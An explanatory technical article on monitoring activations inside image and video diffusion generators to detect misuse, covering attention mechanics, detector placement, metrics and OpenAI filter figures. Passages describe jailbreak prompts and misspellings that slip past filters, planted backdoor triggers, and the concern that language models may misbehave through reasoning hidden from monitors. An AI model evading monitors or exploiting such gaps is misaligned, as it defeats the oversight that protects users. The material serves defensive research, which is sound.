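# Monitoring activations inside image and video generators to detect misuse

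## How an image or video generator works inside, and what a monitor can read

An image or video generator is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture or a moving clip. Most of the widely used ones are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it a little at a time until a picture is left. As it does this, the network computes many intermediate values, called activations. An internal monitor is software that reads these activations and can stop the request before the picture is finished if they match a pattern associated with forbidden content. Operators can run one alongside the more familiar filters that check only the prompt or only the finished picture.

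Autoregressive generators build a picture piece by piece, the way a language model builds a sentence. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) lists them as a separate family from diffusion models. Research on internal monitors has mostly dealt with diffusion models.

### From noise to picture

*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image generators, into four stages. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word (a token). The software then generates a block of random numbers, called noise. A large network processes the block repeatedly, typically 50 times, removing some of the noise on each pass. Finally, a decoder turns the result into pixels.

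That block of numbers is the latent, a compressed form of the picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed running diffusion on latents because running it on raw pixels was slow. By the paper's estimate, making 50,000 pictures that way took about five days on one graphics processor. The researchers trained one network to shrink a picture into a latent and another, the decoder, to restore it. The decoder needs to run only once, at the end, so there is no picture to look at before then unless the system does extra decoding. Some 2026 models, the subject of *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), have gone back to working on pixels.

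Each denoising step is one pass of the network over the latent. The network receives the current latent, the step number and the prompt's vectors, and predicts the noise. A small routine called the scheduler subtracts part of the predicted noise, and the next step starts from the slightly cleaner latent.

Many generators run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerate the difference:

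guided prediction = empty prediction + w × (prompted prediction − empty prediction)

Here w, the guidance scale, sets how strictly the picture follows the prompt. A monitor can use the two runs that this method, classifier-free guidance, already does. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) subtract the activations of the empty run from those of the prompted run, which leaves the part of the network's response that the prompt caused. This requires a generator that does both runs.

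A monitor may find something worth reading as early as the first step. Liu and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a prompt about a girl covered with blood in a bathroom for the first step only, then switched to a prompt about a dog on grass. The final picture still had blood in it. One example is weak evidence, but it fits their broader observation that the early steps fix the layout, while the latent still looks like white noise to a person. The best step to read varies with the model.

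### What video adds

Video generators compress clips in time as well as space. The technical report *Wan* (2025), on an open video model of the same name, describes an encoder that shrinks a clip by a factor of 4 in time and 8 in each spatial direction, with the first frame compressed only in space. An 81-frame clip at 720 × 1280 pixels becomes a latent with 21 time slices of 90 × 160 positions and 16 numbers at each position, about 1/46 as many values as the original. Wan then groups the positions into 2 × 2 patches and arranges them in one sequence of 75,600 tokens, which the network processes in full at every step.

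Video generators add attention across frames, which keeps a face or a car the same from one moment to the next but also carries other content between frames. In *EraseAnything++*, a paper on removing concepts from generators, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that a concept erased from the first frame can come back in later ones through these connections. A monitor that summarises only the start of a clip could likewise miss a concept that appears later.

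### What attention computes

Most of what a monitor reads comes from attention blocks, the parts of the network in which image positions draw information from the prompt's words or from one another. The formula is short:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose the prompt is "a red car" and the block connects the picture to the words. The network multiplies the vector at each image position by a learned matrix to get a query, and the queries together form Q. It multiplies each word's vector by two other learned matrices to get a key and a value, which go into K and V. The product QKᵀ is a table of match scores, with a row for each image position and a column for each word. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax then turns each row into positive numbers that add up to 1, called the attention weights.

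If a position has weights of 0.05 on "a", 0.25 on "red" and 0.70 on "car", its output is 5% of the value of "a" plus 25% of the value of "red" plus 70% of the value of "car". The block adds that mixture to what the position already held, processes it further, and passes the result to the next block. Real networks compute the weights and the mixture in several parallel copies, called heads.

A monitor can read the attention weights (which positions matched which words) or the attention output (what the positions received), which carry different information. In a *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) experiment on the generator Flux, swapping the keys between "cat" and "dog" changed the picture's meaning little, while swapping the values turned one animal into the other. The experiment covers only one pair of words in one model, but it is a reason for caution about monitors that use the attention weights alone.

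The attention weights are good at showing where in the picture a concept appears, even when the word for it isn't in the user's prompt. Liu and colleagues generated a picture from the prompt "a naked woman" and computed the weights with a key made from the word "sexual". Within about the first ten steps, the weights were high in the region with the body. Their detector, Wukong, uses this method to check the picture, as it forms, against a fixed list of seven forbidden categories.

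Fast implementations of attention never write out the attention weights, so a monitor that reads them needs a slower implementation. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that switching from optimised attention to a plain version that exposes the weights raised the time to generate one image from 27.8 to 36.8 seconds on Flux.1-dev, and from 24.7 to 60.5 seconds on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Reading the weights in only a few blocks avoids most of this slowdown. Reading a block's output instead avoids all of it, since the network has to compute the output anyway.

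### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

The older Stable Diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent through a series of blocks, processes it at the smallest size, and enlarges it again. Cross-attention layers carry information from the prompt to the image, but not back. In these layers, the queries come from image positions, and the keys and values come from the prompt. Separate self-attention layers pass information between image positions.

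*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal et al., 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, replaced this with a transformer that joins the text and image tokens into one sequence and runs a single attention operation over all of it, called joint attention. Text and image tokens keep separate weights, but the text vectors now change as the picture develops, whereas a U-Net feeds the same fixed text into every block. Flux uses the same design, and by November 2026 *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* treated it as standard for modern generators.

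Shin and colleagues show how to find the U-Net's two kinds of attention inside the newer design's single attention table. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens, so its table has 4,429 rows and columns. The table splits into four rectangles: image to image, image queries on text keys, text queries on image keys, and text to text. The first behaves much like a U-Net's self-attention and the second much like its cross-attention. The third, in which text draws on the image, has no counterpart in a U-Net.

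A monitor built for a U-Net's cross-attention can't be reused unchanged on the image-to-text block of a joint attention matrix, because the weights are normalized over different sets of tokens. In a U-Net with 77 text tokens, each image position spreads a total weight of 1 over those 77 tokens. In joint attention, it spreads that 1 over 4,429 tokens, most of them parts of the picture, so the share that lands on text can be large or tiny. Entropy, a common measure of how evenly the weights spread, has a maximum of about 4.3 in the first case and 8.4 in the second, so a threshold tuned on one is meaningless on the other.

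Some monitors depend on components that other generators lack. Wukong, for example, reuses the learned query and key matrices of the last cross-attention layer in a U-Net, but Fan and colleagues point out that Flux has no explicit cross-attention layers. Text encoders differ too. Early Stable Diffusion models used CLIP, which handles single words well, whereas Flux uses T5, which its developers trained for whole sentences. Fan and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours of "nude" among T5's word vectors were "lean", "deer" and "girl", which could be a problem for a detector built from a list of forbidden words.

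Li and colleagues ran Wukong, presumably in an adapted form, on five generators and set every threshold to wrongly flag 5% of harmless prompts. It caught 80% to 87% of unsafe requests on the three U-Nets, and 78% and 76% on the two transformers, a modest decline. Their own method caught 92% to 96% across all five, but they fitted a separate detector for every generator and every forbidden concept, so the procedure for building detectors carried over rather than any single detector.

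A builder also can't tell from the label "transformer" which kind of attention a model uses. Wan is a diffusion transformer that takes in text by cross-attention, as does the PixArt family of image models. Sources appear to disagree about Open-Sora, an open video generator. *SafeCA* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes cross-attention as a core part of the typical video block and tests its defence on Open-Sora, while Fan and colleagues say Open-Sora has no such layer. Most likely, the two groups used different releases. A builder can be sure only by checking the code of the exact version.

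### Three places to put a detector

A prompt filter reads the request before any denoising. It is cheap, and it has no idea what picture will come out. Liu and colleagues put a number on this. They wrote 7,640 prompts around forbidden themes, generated ten pictures from each with different random starting noise, and had the language model GPT-4o-mini label every picture. It found forbidden content in 54% of the pictures, yet 90% of the prompts produced at least one such picture. For both figures to hold, about 40% of the prompts at the very least must have given some acceptable pictures and some forbidden ones. No filter that sees only the words can be right about both. (The labels deserve a pinch of salt. In the pair the paper prints, both pictures show hands, and GPT-4o-mini called one artistic and the other sexual.)

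Video generators that start from a supplied picture are harder to monitor. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) includes a starting frame of hands next to a knife. With a prompt about chopping vegetables, the frame leads to a cooking clip, and with a different prompt it leads to a video of self-harm. The frame alone would pass a safety check, and a vaguer version of the self-harm prompt might too.

The output filter, at the other end of the pipeline, classifies the finished picture or clip. It checks the output itself, which is what matters, but the generator has to finish each picture or clip before the filter can reject it. Running the same classifier on a half-finished picture does not help much. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *FlowGuard* that ordinary image classifiers do little better than guessing on noisy intermediate images.

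An internal monitor works between the two, and it has several things to choose from:

| What the monitor reads | Example |
|---|---|
| The latent, roughly decoded into a small image | Yang and colleagues |
| Features just before an attention layer | Liu and colleagues |
| The difference between prompted and empty runs | Li and colleagues |
| Attention outputs, compared with those of harmless prompts | Liang and colleagues |

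Yang and colleagues chose the first option because latents differ in shape and statistics from model to model. They fit a very simple decoder for each generator, in some cases from only 100 examples, and use one classifier for all of them. The other three go deeper into the network and lose that portability.

Flux.1-dev has 57 blocks, so at 28 steps a single picture passes through 1,596 combinations of block and step, each with thousands of vectors. Instead of storing every activation, monitors summarize each block with statistics such as the mean and typical size of each channel (one of the numbers in every position's vector). The choice of blocks and steps matters for accuracy.

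### Four things that papers call "unsafe"

Liu and colleagues label a case unsafe if the generated image contains violence, nudity or one of five other kinds of forbidden material. Li and colleagues label the request instead, because they want to stop risky inputs whether or not the attack works. If a prompt asks for nudity but produces only a blurry image, they count a miss when the monitor lets it through, while Liu and colleagues would count the case as harmless. Recall figures from the two papers therefore measure different things, even where the test prompts come from the same collections.

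A disguised request, which papers call a jailbreak or an adversarial prompt, asks for forbidden content in wording chosen to get past a filter. Even a misspelling can work. When Fan and colleagues blocked Nike by zeroing the attention to that word, "Nikke" brought it back. Liang and colleagues compared 128 disguised requests with 128 ordinary ones and found that the attention features of the two groups drifted apart over the denoising steps. A detector built on such a comparison may learn to detect strange phrasing as much as forbidden content, so it would need a separate test on bluntly worded requests for the same content.

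An attacker can also plant a trigger, known as a backdoor, by tampering with the model so that a certain word or pattern produces a picture the attacker chose. The picture may look innocent, and the person who types the trigger may not know it exists. Since there may be no forbidden content to find, detectors look for departures from the model's normal behaviour. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026), for instance, strengthens and weakens cross-attention and measures how far the model's response to a request differs from its responses to a small set of harmless requests.

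That approach can also flag harmless requests, because a prompt in a rarely used language, a 300-word shot list or a request at an odd resolution is far from the usual traffic too.

Misuse means a use that breaks the law or the service's rules, and only some of what a monitor detects is misuse. Liu and colleagues mention services that let subscribers make adult images and refuse everyone else, so the same picture can be misuse from one account and a paid feature for another. A disguised request is usually an attempt at misuse, unless the service's own testers wrote it. If the model contains a planted trigger, the wrongdoer is whoever altered the model. A monitor's score doesn't reflect these distinctions, because the activations don't contain the account type or the history of the model file.

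### How to count hits and mistakes

A monitor gives each request a score and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. Here is an invented batch of 100 requests:

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all requests that violate the rules, here 10 in 100, or 10%. Recall is the share of violating requests that the monitor flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. Papers usually call recall the true-positive rate and the false-alarm rate the false-positive rate. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 8 of 17, or 47%. Precision drops as violating requests become rarer, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, which matters a lot when an operator sets a threshold for real traffic.

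AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the fraction of all possible pairs, each with one violating and one harmless request, in which the violating request scores higher. Here there are 900 pairs, so if the violating request scores higher in 810 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5, and a result below that means violating requests tend to score lower than harmless ones. On one set of disguised prompts, Liu and colleagues measured 0.18 for a simple list of banned words, because the disguise had removed the words on the list.

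An operator cannot tell from a good AUROC how many violating requests will get through at a tolerable rate of false alarms. In the table above, every flagged request outscores every unflagged one, which fixes the order of 666 of the 900 pairs (648 ranked correctly and 18 incorrectly). The order of the other 234 depends on the scores within the flagged group and within the unflagged group. An 80% recall at a 10% false-alarm rate is therefore compatible with any AUROC from 0.72 to 0.98.

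## Deciding whether an internal monitor is worth adding

Large services such as ChatGPT already check the request before generation and the image after it. An internal monitor is worth adding if it catches misuse that those checks miss, or catches the same misuse sooner or for less money. So a builder first needs to know how much the existing checks miss. OpenAI has published figures on this for ChatGPT's image generator.

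### What the existing checks catch

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes two layers of checks in ChatGPT. The prompt layer checks the request before image generation starts and refuses it if it appears to break the rules. The image layer is a "safety reasoning model" that can read both text and images. OpenAI trained this model to reason about its content rules. It checks everything the user supplied, then the finished image before the user sees it.

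To test the layers, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, generated the pictures without blocking them, and checked whether each layer would have stopped them. A separate grading model labelled the pictures that broke the rules, using a consensus of ten judgements. OpenAI ran the test in instant mode and in thinking mode, where the system reasons about the request first and can search the web.

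| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Both layers caught it | 469 | 173 |
| Only the image layer caught it | 129 | 184 |
| Only the prompt layer caught it | 60 | 49 |
| Neither caught it | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In instant mode, the image layer caught 87.3% of the violating pictures, the prompt layer caught 77.2%, and the two together caught 96.1%. In thinking mode, the image layer caught 76.9%, the prompt layer 47.8%, and the two together 87.5%.

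The two modes let through almost the same number of violating pictures as a share of all pictures generated, 0.9% and 0.8%. Thinking mode produced far fewer violating pictures in the first place, because OpenAI trained it to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture. Its result probably looks worse because this training removed the easy cases and left the hard ones for the filters.

OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of the instant-mode prompts ended safely. This is true, but it makes the filters look a bit more effective than they were, since 78% of the pictures were harmless before filtering.

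The main omission is the false-alarm rate. In instant mode, 2,427 pictures did not break the rules, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of those its layers would have blocked. A filter that blocked every picture would get a perfect score on this test. A smaller problem is that the grading model may miss some of the same violations as the safety reasoning model. Those pictures would count as harmless, making the measured recall too high.

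In September OpenAI released Images 2.5, which consists of two models called Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes much the same layers, plus a combined check of the uploaded picture and the prompt, meant to catch malicious edits. The hands-and-knife example in *SafeGen-Bench* calls for this sort of check. This time OpenAI doesn't give recall for each layer, only the share of adversarial prompts that ended with a forbidden picture being shown to the user, which was 1.09% for Sunburst, 1.41% for Flare and 1.64% for the older Images 2.0. OpenAI notes that none of these differences was statistically significant. The 1.64% is nearly double the rate reported for Images 2.0 in April, so OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grading or the filters in between, and the results in the two cards can't be compared.

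The breakdown by type of content is more useful. OpenAI prints only percentages, but they are consistent with quite small sets of prompts:

| Sunburst, by type of request | Prompts (inferred) | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 193 | 20 | 172 | 1 |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 245 | 213 | 25 | 7 |
| Extremism | 39 | 33 | 6 | 0 |

The zero rate for extremism is based on perhaps 39 prompts, so the true rate could easily be several percent. For sexual content, the checks stopped 172 of the 173 requests that did not end in a safe picture. For wrongdoing, they stopped 25 of 32, or 78%. These ratios slightly overstate how well the checks work, because OpenAI counts any blocked prompt as a success, even one that would have produced a harmless picture.

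The numbers are small, but they suggest that an internal monitor trained to detect nudity would have almost nothing left to find on a service like this one. The forbidden pictures that get through are more often about wrongdoing, and judging those can depend heavily on what the picture is for, which is probably hard to detect from activations.

A bioweapons expert reviewed pictures from OpenAI's Images 2.0, such as infographics, and judged that in limited cases they were accurate enough to help a novice make dangerous substances. In response, OpenAI wrote a biology policy for pictures and applied it to every input and output. The danger of such an infographic depends on whether its small text is correct. A monitor that summarises an early denoising step might detect that the model is drawing an infographic, but it's hard to see how it could check whether the instructions are correct.

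### Who reads activations in a live service

OpenAI's two cards don't mention a detector that reads the image generator's activations, and neither does the child-safety policy of Runway, which makes video generators. *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) describes checks on user uploads, classifiers that look for attempts to make sexual content involving children, and human review of everything those checks flag. Runway sent 516 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2025, but it gives no accuracy figures for any of its classifiers.

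Companies don't publish every defence they use, so the lack of any mention of internal monitors is only weak evidence that no commercial image or video generator has one. But the companies' documents give builders no performance figures from live traffic. The figures for monitors such as Wukong come from experiments on openly available generators.

Internal monitoring is further along in language models than in image and video generators. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tools that translate a language model's activations into readable sentences, including one it describes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Tools of this kind now feed monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

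The reasons for building internal monitors are specific to language models. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that reading a model's answers and written reasoning may stop being enough, because newer models do more of their work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. OpenAI has reported a similar loss of visibility between two of its models. The concern is that a model could misbehave in ways its text doesn't reveal.

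With an image generator the picture itself is usually the harm, and the finished picture is there for anyone to inspect. No amount of hidden computation makes a violent picture less violent. So the main argument for reading a language model's activations mostly fails to carry over, and a service that wants to read an image generator's activations needs other reasons. (Thinking mode is a partial exception, because a reasoning model sits in front of the generator, and a monitor built for language models could be useful there.)

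### What reading inside could add

The most obvious benefit of an internal monitor is stopping generation early. If the monitor detects at step 10 of 50 that an image will break the rules, the service can skip the other 40 steps.

This saving is easy to overrate, though. The monitor adds some work to every request and saves work only on the requests it stops. Ignoring false alarms, it reduces the total computation only if

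extra work per request < b × r × s

where b is the base rate, r is the monitor's recall, s is the share of the generation that a stop avoids, and the extra work is a fraction of the cost of one full generation. Suppose 1% of requests are violating, the monitor catches 90% of them, and each stop avoids 80% of the work. Then the monitor has to cost less than 0.72% of a generation, or about 0.2 seconds on a picture that takes 30. If 22% of requests were violating, as in OpenAI's instant-mode test, the limit would be about 16%. The plain attention code that Shin and colleagues timed on Flux added 32%, which is over the limit in both cases. A cheap classifier on attention outputs might well come in under it.

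Liu and colleagues report that Wukong saves time, but the saving in a live service would depend on the share of requests that are misuse, which is likely to be far lower than in a set of test prompts.

Generators are also getting faster, so stopping a generation early saves less time. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026), the quicker of the two Images 2.6 models can make a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds. Skipping 80% of that saves less than five seconds on a request that the service would refuse anyway. A monitor could save more on long video clips, since each one takes much more compute to generate, while the compute for a small classifier need not grow nearly as much.

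In some cases, such as live video, delay is a problem regardless of how much compute the checks use. McDowell mentions that Runway is moving towards content generated in real time, where the viewer may be watching the start of a clip before the end exists. An output filter could still check the stream in short pieces, but each piece would have to wait for the filter or go out unchecked. A monitor that worked during denoising could flag a problem before the piece was finished.

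Another is material that nobody should make, above all sexual images of children. An output filter can keep such a picture from the user, but only after the service's own computers have produced it. A monitor that stops the process before the decoder runs can prevent the picture from being produced, and I think this is the best moral argument for internal monitors. Unfortunately, detectors for this material are also the hardest to build. The usual method needs activations from many violating generations, which a builder can't lawfully make. McDowell notes that Runway tests its models for this only as far as the law permits. A builder would have to rely on stand-ins, or on a method that learns from harmless requests alone.

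The remaining argument for an internal monitor is that it can respond to what the model is drawing, however the user words the request. In OpenAI's thinking-mode results, the prompt layer missed 242 of the 464 violating pictures, but the image layer, which also works from the picture's content, caught 184 of those 242. So independence from wording is a good reason to prefer an internal monitor to a prompt filter, but not to an output filter.

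The independence is also only partial, because cross-attention and the signal that Li and colleagues read both depend on the prompt's vectors. A disguised prompt that confuses the text encoder could therefore affect either. The roughly decoded latents that Yang and colleagues classify should depend least on the prompt's wording.

An output filter can't detect a planted trigger when the triggered picture looks innocent. This risk matters little to most services that train their own model from scratch, but much more to sites that host models and LoRA adapters (small files of weight changes) from strangers, though those sites can also screen the files before anyone runs them.

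### What counts against it

The main objection to adding an internal monitor is that good filters already exist outside the generator, some of them available off the shelf. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, lists Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API, both of which classify images and videos. OpenAI runs Thorn's classifier on uploads alongside hash matching, which compares a fingerprint of each uploaded file with fingerprints of known abuse images. Hash matching is of little use on newly generated images because nobody has fingerprints of them yet. Classifiers don't have that limitation, and they work the same way whichever model made the image.

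An internal monitor does not carry over to a new model. OpenAI released Images 2.0 on April 21, 2026, two Images 2.5 models on September 8 and two Images 2.6 models on November 4, only eight weeks later. A team that fitted its detectors one by one, as Li and colleagues do, would have needed 45 in under seven months to cover the nine policy areas in the Images 2.5 card on all five models. Fitting each detector may take little time, but testing it and choosing its threshold takes longer, and the new model can't be released with the monitor running until that work is done.

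Yang and colleagues' approach has less of this problem because its classifier carries over to the next model. I think that makes it more practical for a company that updates its models every couple of months, even if a detector that reads deeper in the network turns out to be somewhat more accurate.

A diffusion monitor also may not fit the model. When OpenAI introduced image generation in GPT-4o, it described the model as autoregressive, and the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't give an architecture. A monitor that depends on denoising steps has no obvious equivalent in a generator without them.

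A service's rules also change, sometimes faster than its models. A probe is trained on one fixed definition of what is forbidden, so when the rules change, somebody has to collect new examples and retrain it. Filters that read the policy as text avoid this retraining. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes open models that take the developer's written policy along with the text to be judged, so a team can change the rules by editing a document. These models classify text, not images, but OpenAI's safety reasoning model for images also works by reasoning about written policies.

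False alarms deserve more weight than they usually get in this decision. The 5% rate that Li and colleagues used is reasonable for comparing methods but far too high for a large live service. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports more than 3 billion images a week in September, and CIOL reports about 4 billion by November. At that volume, a 5% false-alarm rate would flag roughly 200 million harmless images every week, and even 0.1% would flag 4 million. Runway can have people review every flag because it has few enough of them. A monitor with these error rates could only pass its flags to a slower and better check, probably the output filter that the service already had.

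Finally, a monitor protects only the copies of the model that its owner runs. Some developers publish their generator's weights for anyone to download. The monitor is separate code that runs alongside the network, so anyone with the files can delete it, usually without affecting the pictures. The same is true of an output filter, so neither will do much about someone making forbidden pictures at home. For that, a developer would have to change the weights themselves, as concept-erasure methods like that of Fan and colleagues attempt to do.

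Companies that build an app on somebody else's generator send it a prompt and get back a picture. They don't receive the activations, so they can filter only the prompt and the picture.

Internal monitors are therefore an option only for developers who run their own models and hosts who run models published by others. Hosts probably have more to gain. They may not have safety systems as polished as OpenAI's, they can't always vouch for the files they run, and their open models may have had little training in refusing bad requests or steering them somewhere harmless. But a host may run hundreds of different models, and the work of fitting monitors grows with each one.

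### Measuring what a monitor would add

A monitor's published recall is a poor guide to how much it would add to existing filters, because different detectors tend to catch the same easy cases. OpenAI's table shows this on a small scale. In instant mode, the prompt layer caught 77% of all violating pictures but only 69% (60 of 87) of those the image layer missed. Those 60 pictures, 8.8% of the violating total, are all the detection that the prompt layer adds to the image layer. OpenAI reports this added share separately, and it is the right figure to ask for when considering any internal monitor.

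In the instant-mode test, a perfect monitor could have caught only 27 more pictures, raising the combined recall from 96.1% to 100%. In thinking mode, it could have caught 58 more, raising recall by 12.5 percentage points. A monitor with 90% recall on a standard benchmark might catch most of these pictures or hardly any, depending on whether the generator's activations also look ordinary for pictures that the filters miss.

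To measure what the monitor adds, the operator runs adversarial prompts through the full system while the monitor records scores but blocks nothing, and a grader labels every finished picture. The monitor's recall on the violating pictures that all the existing filters passed is the extra protection it offers. The operator also needs to run a large sample of ordinary requests and count the harmless ones that only the monitor flags, since blocking these would newly inconvenience real users.

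The first half of the test is expensive because the leftover group is small. If a monitor caught 14 of 27 leftover pictures, its true recall on such pictures could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to about 70%. To collect 100 of them at the rate in OpenAI's instant-mode test, an operator would have to generate roughly 11,500 pictures from prompts designed to break the rules. That is affordable for still images. For video, it could cost more than building the monitor, because each clip is expensive and a person or an automated system has to watch it.

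## Choosing which blocks, steps and statistics to read

A builder adding an internal monitor has to choose which blocks and steps to read and which statistics to keep, because there are usually too few labelled examples to use everything. Li and colleagues had only 400 examples to fit each of their detectors, while generating one picture with Flux.1-dev involves 1,596 combinations of block and step. Most of the evidence on where to read comes from work on suppressing forbidden content rather than detecting it, which limits how far it applies to a monitor.

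### Ways of summarising a block

These are the usual statistics, roughly from the crudest to the most specific:

| Statistic | What moves it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the whole block | The overall strength of the response | Which channels responded |
| Entropy of attention weights | How evenly a position spreads its attention | Which word gets the attention |
| Mean of each channel | A push in one direction across the picture | Effects that cancel between positions |
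| Variance or root mean square of each channel | Strong activity, even in a small region | The direction of the push |
| Attention on a chosen word | How much the picture draws on that word | Content that arrives by another route |
| Similarity to stored examples | Resemblance to a known concept | Anything missing from the store |
| Score of a probe | Whatever separated the training examples | Anything the training examples lacked |

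The mean can hide activity because positive and negative values cancel. A channel that holds 3, −3, 3 and −3 at four positions has a mean of 0, the same as a channel that holds only zeros. The root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared value, is 3 for the first channel and 0 for the second. But RMS loses the sign, so a channel that holds 3 everywhere has the same RMS as one that holds −3 everywhere. The variance equals RMS² − mean², so a monitor that stores the mean and the RMS can compute the variance without storing anything else.

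Li and colleagues tested the means and RMS values separately and together, using the difference between the prompted and empty runs on five generators. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector caught 85.9% of unsafe requests with the means alone, 82.6% with the RMS values alone, and 94.5% with both.

The norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared values in a block. Because it is a single number, it can show that something unusual is happening but not what. It also grows with the size of the picture, so four times as many positions holding similar values will double the norm even if the content is the same. The root mean square (RMS) avoids this because it averages the squared values instead of summing them.

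Entropy applies to attention weights:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose an image position has match scores of 2, 1 and 0 with the three words of a prompt. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy is 0.27 + 0.34 + 0.22 = 0.83. Equal scores would give each word a weight of a third and an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three words. Low entropy means the position draws mostly on one or two words.

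Attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 give an entropy of 0.83, and so do scores of 0, 1 and 2, so a position that attends mostly to "blood" can have the same entropy as one that attends mostly to "tulip". That makes entropy a poor detector of forbidden content by itself, though it could help find a planted trigger that draws attention from all over the picture. Entropy also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the words in the same order but cuts the entropy to 0.44. Heads may differ in the size of their scores, so it is safer to compare each head with its own record on harmless requests than with other heads.

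A monitor can also measure attention to one particular word. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this on Flux.1-dev. For each attention head, it averages the top 5% of the weights from all image positions to the word, since most objects fill only a small part of the picture. Flux has 57 blocks with 24 heads each, so every word gets a profile of 1,368 numbers. The system compares this profile with stored profiles for risky concepts and for 100 harmless objects, and treats the word as risky if its profile is closer to the risky ones.

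One test of whether these profiles carry meaning used 1,500 prompts about 100 kinds of object and matched each held-out profile to its nearest stored neighbour. The neighbour was the right kind of object 98.7% of the time. The evidence for nudity is weaker. Profiles of the word "nude" were far more similar to the average "nude" profile than to those of the harmless objects, but that comparison doesn't show how often a harmless word, such as "swimsuit", would have a profile close to that of "nude".

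### Where in the network the signal is

Li and colleagues compared detectors fitted at several depths. On SDXL, recall for nudity was 73.6% at the earliest layer they tried and 97.6% at the middle block. For violence on Z-Image, a transformer, recall rose from 42.4% at the first layer to 95.5% at layer 14. The best layer varied with the generator and the concept, but intermediate layers generally did better.

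A possible explanation comes from *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method called UVR and maps attention through Flux.1-dev and its editing version, Flux.1-kontext. Flux has 19 double-stream blocks, which keep separate weights for text and image, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, which use one set for both. The researchers averaged the attention between groups of tokens in each block at each step, using ten prompts. In the double-stream blocks, text tokens attended mostly to text and image tokens to image. Much of the information flow from prompt to image happened in the single-stream blocks.

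They then damaged the network to see what each part does. Adding noise to the text attention of the first block produced pictures that looked fine but no longer matched the prompt, and the later blocks couldn't correct this. Skipping the last block spoiled colours and fine texture but left the content mostly intact. Disrupting almost any single block between these two had little effect. If neighbouring blocks do much the same work, the exact choice of block to monitor probably matters less.

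UVR reads single-stream block 10, the 29th of 57 blocks. The researchers chose it because the attention maps of the intermediate blocks looked consistent, and they don't report a comparison of detection scores across blocks. To collect examples, they generate a few forbidden pictures, mark the offending regions with a segmentation tool, and save the attention outputs of those patches at the last denoising step. During a new generation, UVR scores each patch by how well it matches the saved patches on average and treats patches above a threshold as unsafe.

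UVR can work with a very small store. On a set of disguised prompts, 43.2% of the unprotected model's pictures contained nudity. Suppressing the patches that UVR marked reduced this to 9.3% with a store of 29 patches from two pictures, and to 8.9% with 125 patches from eight pictures.

They also compared the stored patches with the simpler method of reading attention to the concept's word. Each cell gives the accuracy and then the false-alarm rate on 1,000 harmless captions:

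| Concept | Attention on the word | Stored patches, text-to-image | Stored patches, editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 93% / 5% | 98% / 6% | 98% / 7% |
| Pikachu | 97% / 1% | 99% / 4% | 99% / 2% |
| Weapon | 88% / 18% | 88% / 18% | 91% / 9% |
| Blood | 99% / 0% | 99% / 1% | 96% / 1% |

For ordinary text-to-image generation, the stored patches never had a lower false-alarm rate than the word, and an 18% rate for weapons is far too high for a live service. Stored patches are more useful for editing, where the forbidden material can come from the uploaded picture while the instruction asks only for a necklace, so no word in the prompt reveals it.

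The matching also added about 2 seconds of computation to a generation that otherwise lasted 19. This is roughly 10% overhead, far above the break-even level of about 0.7% when one request in a hundred is a violation.

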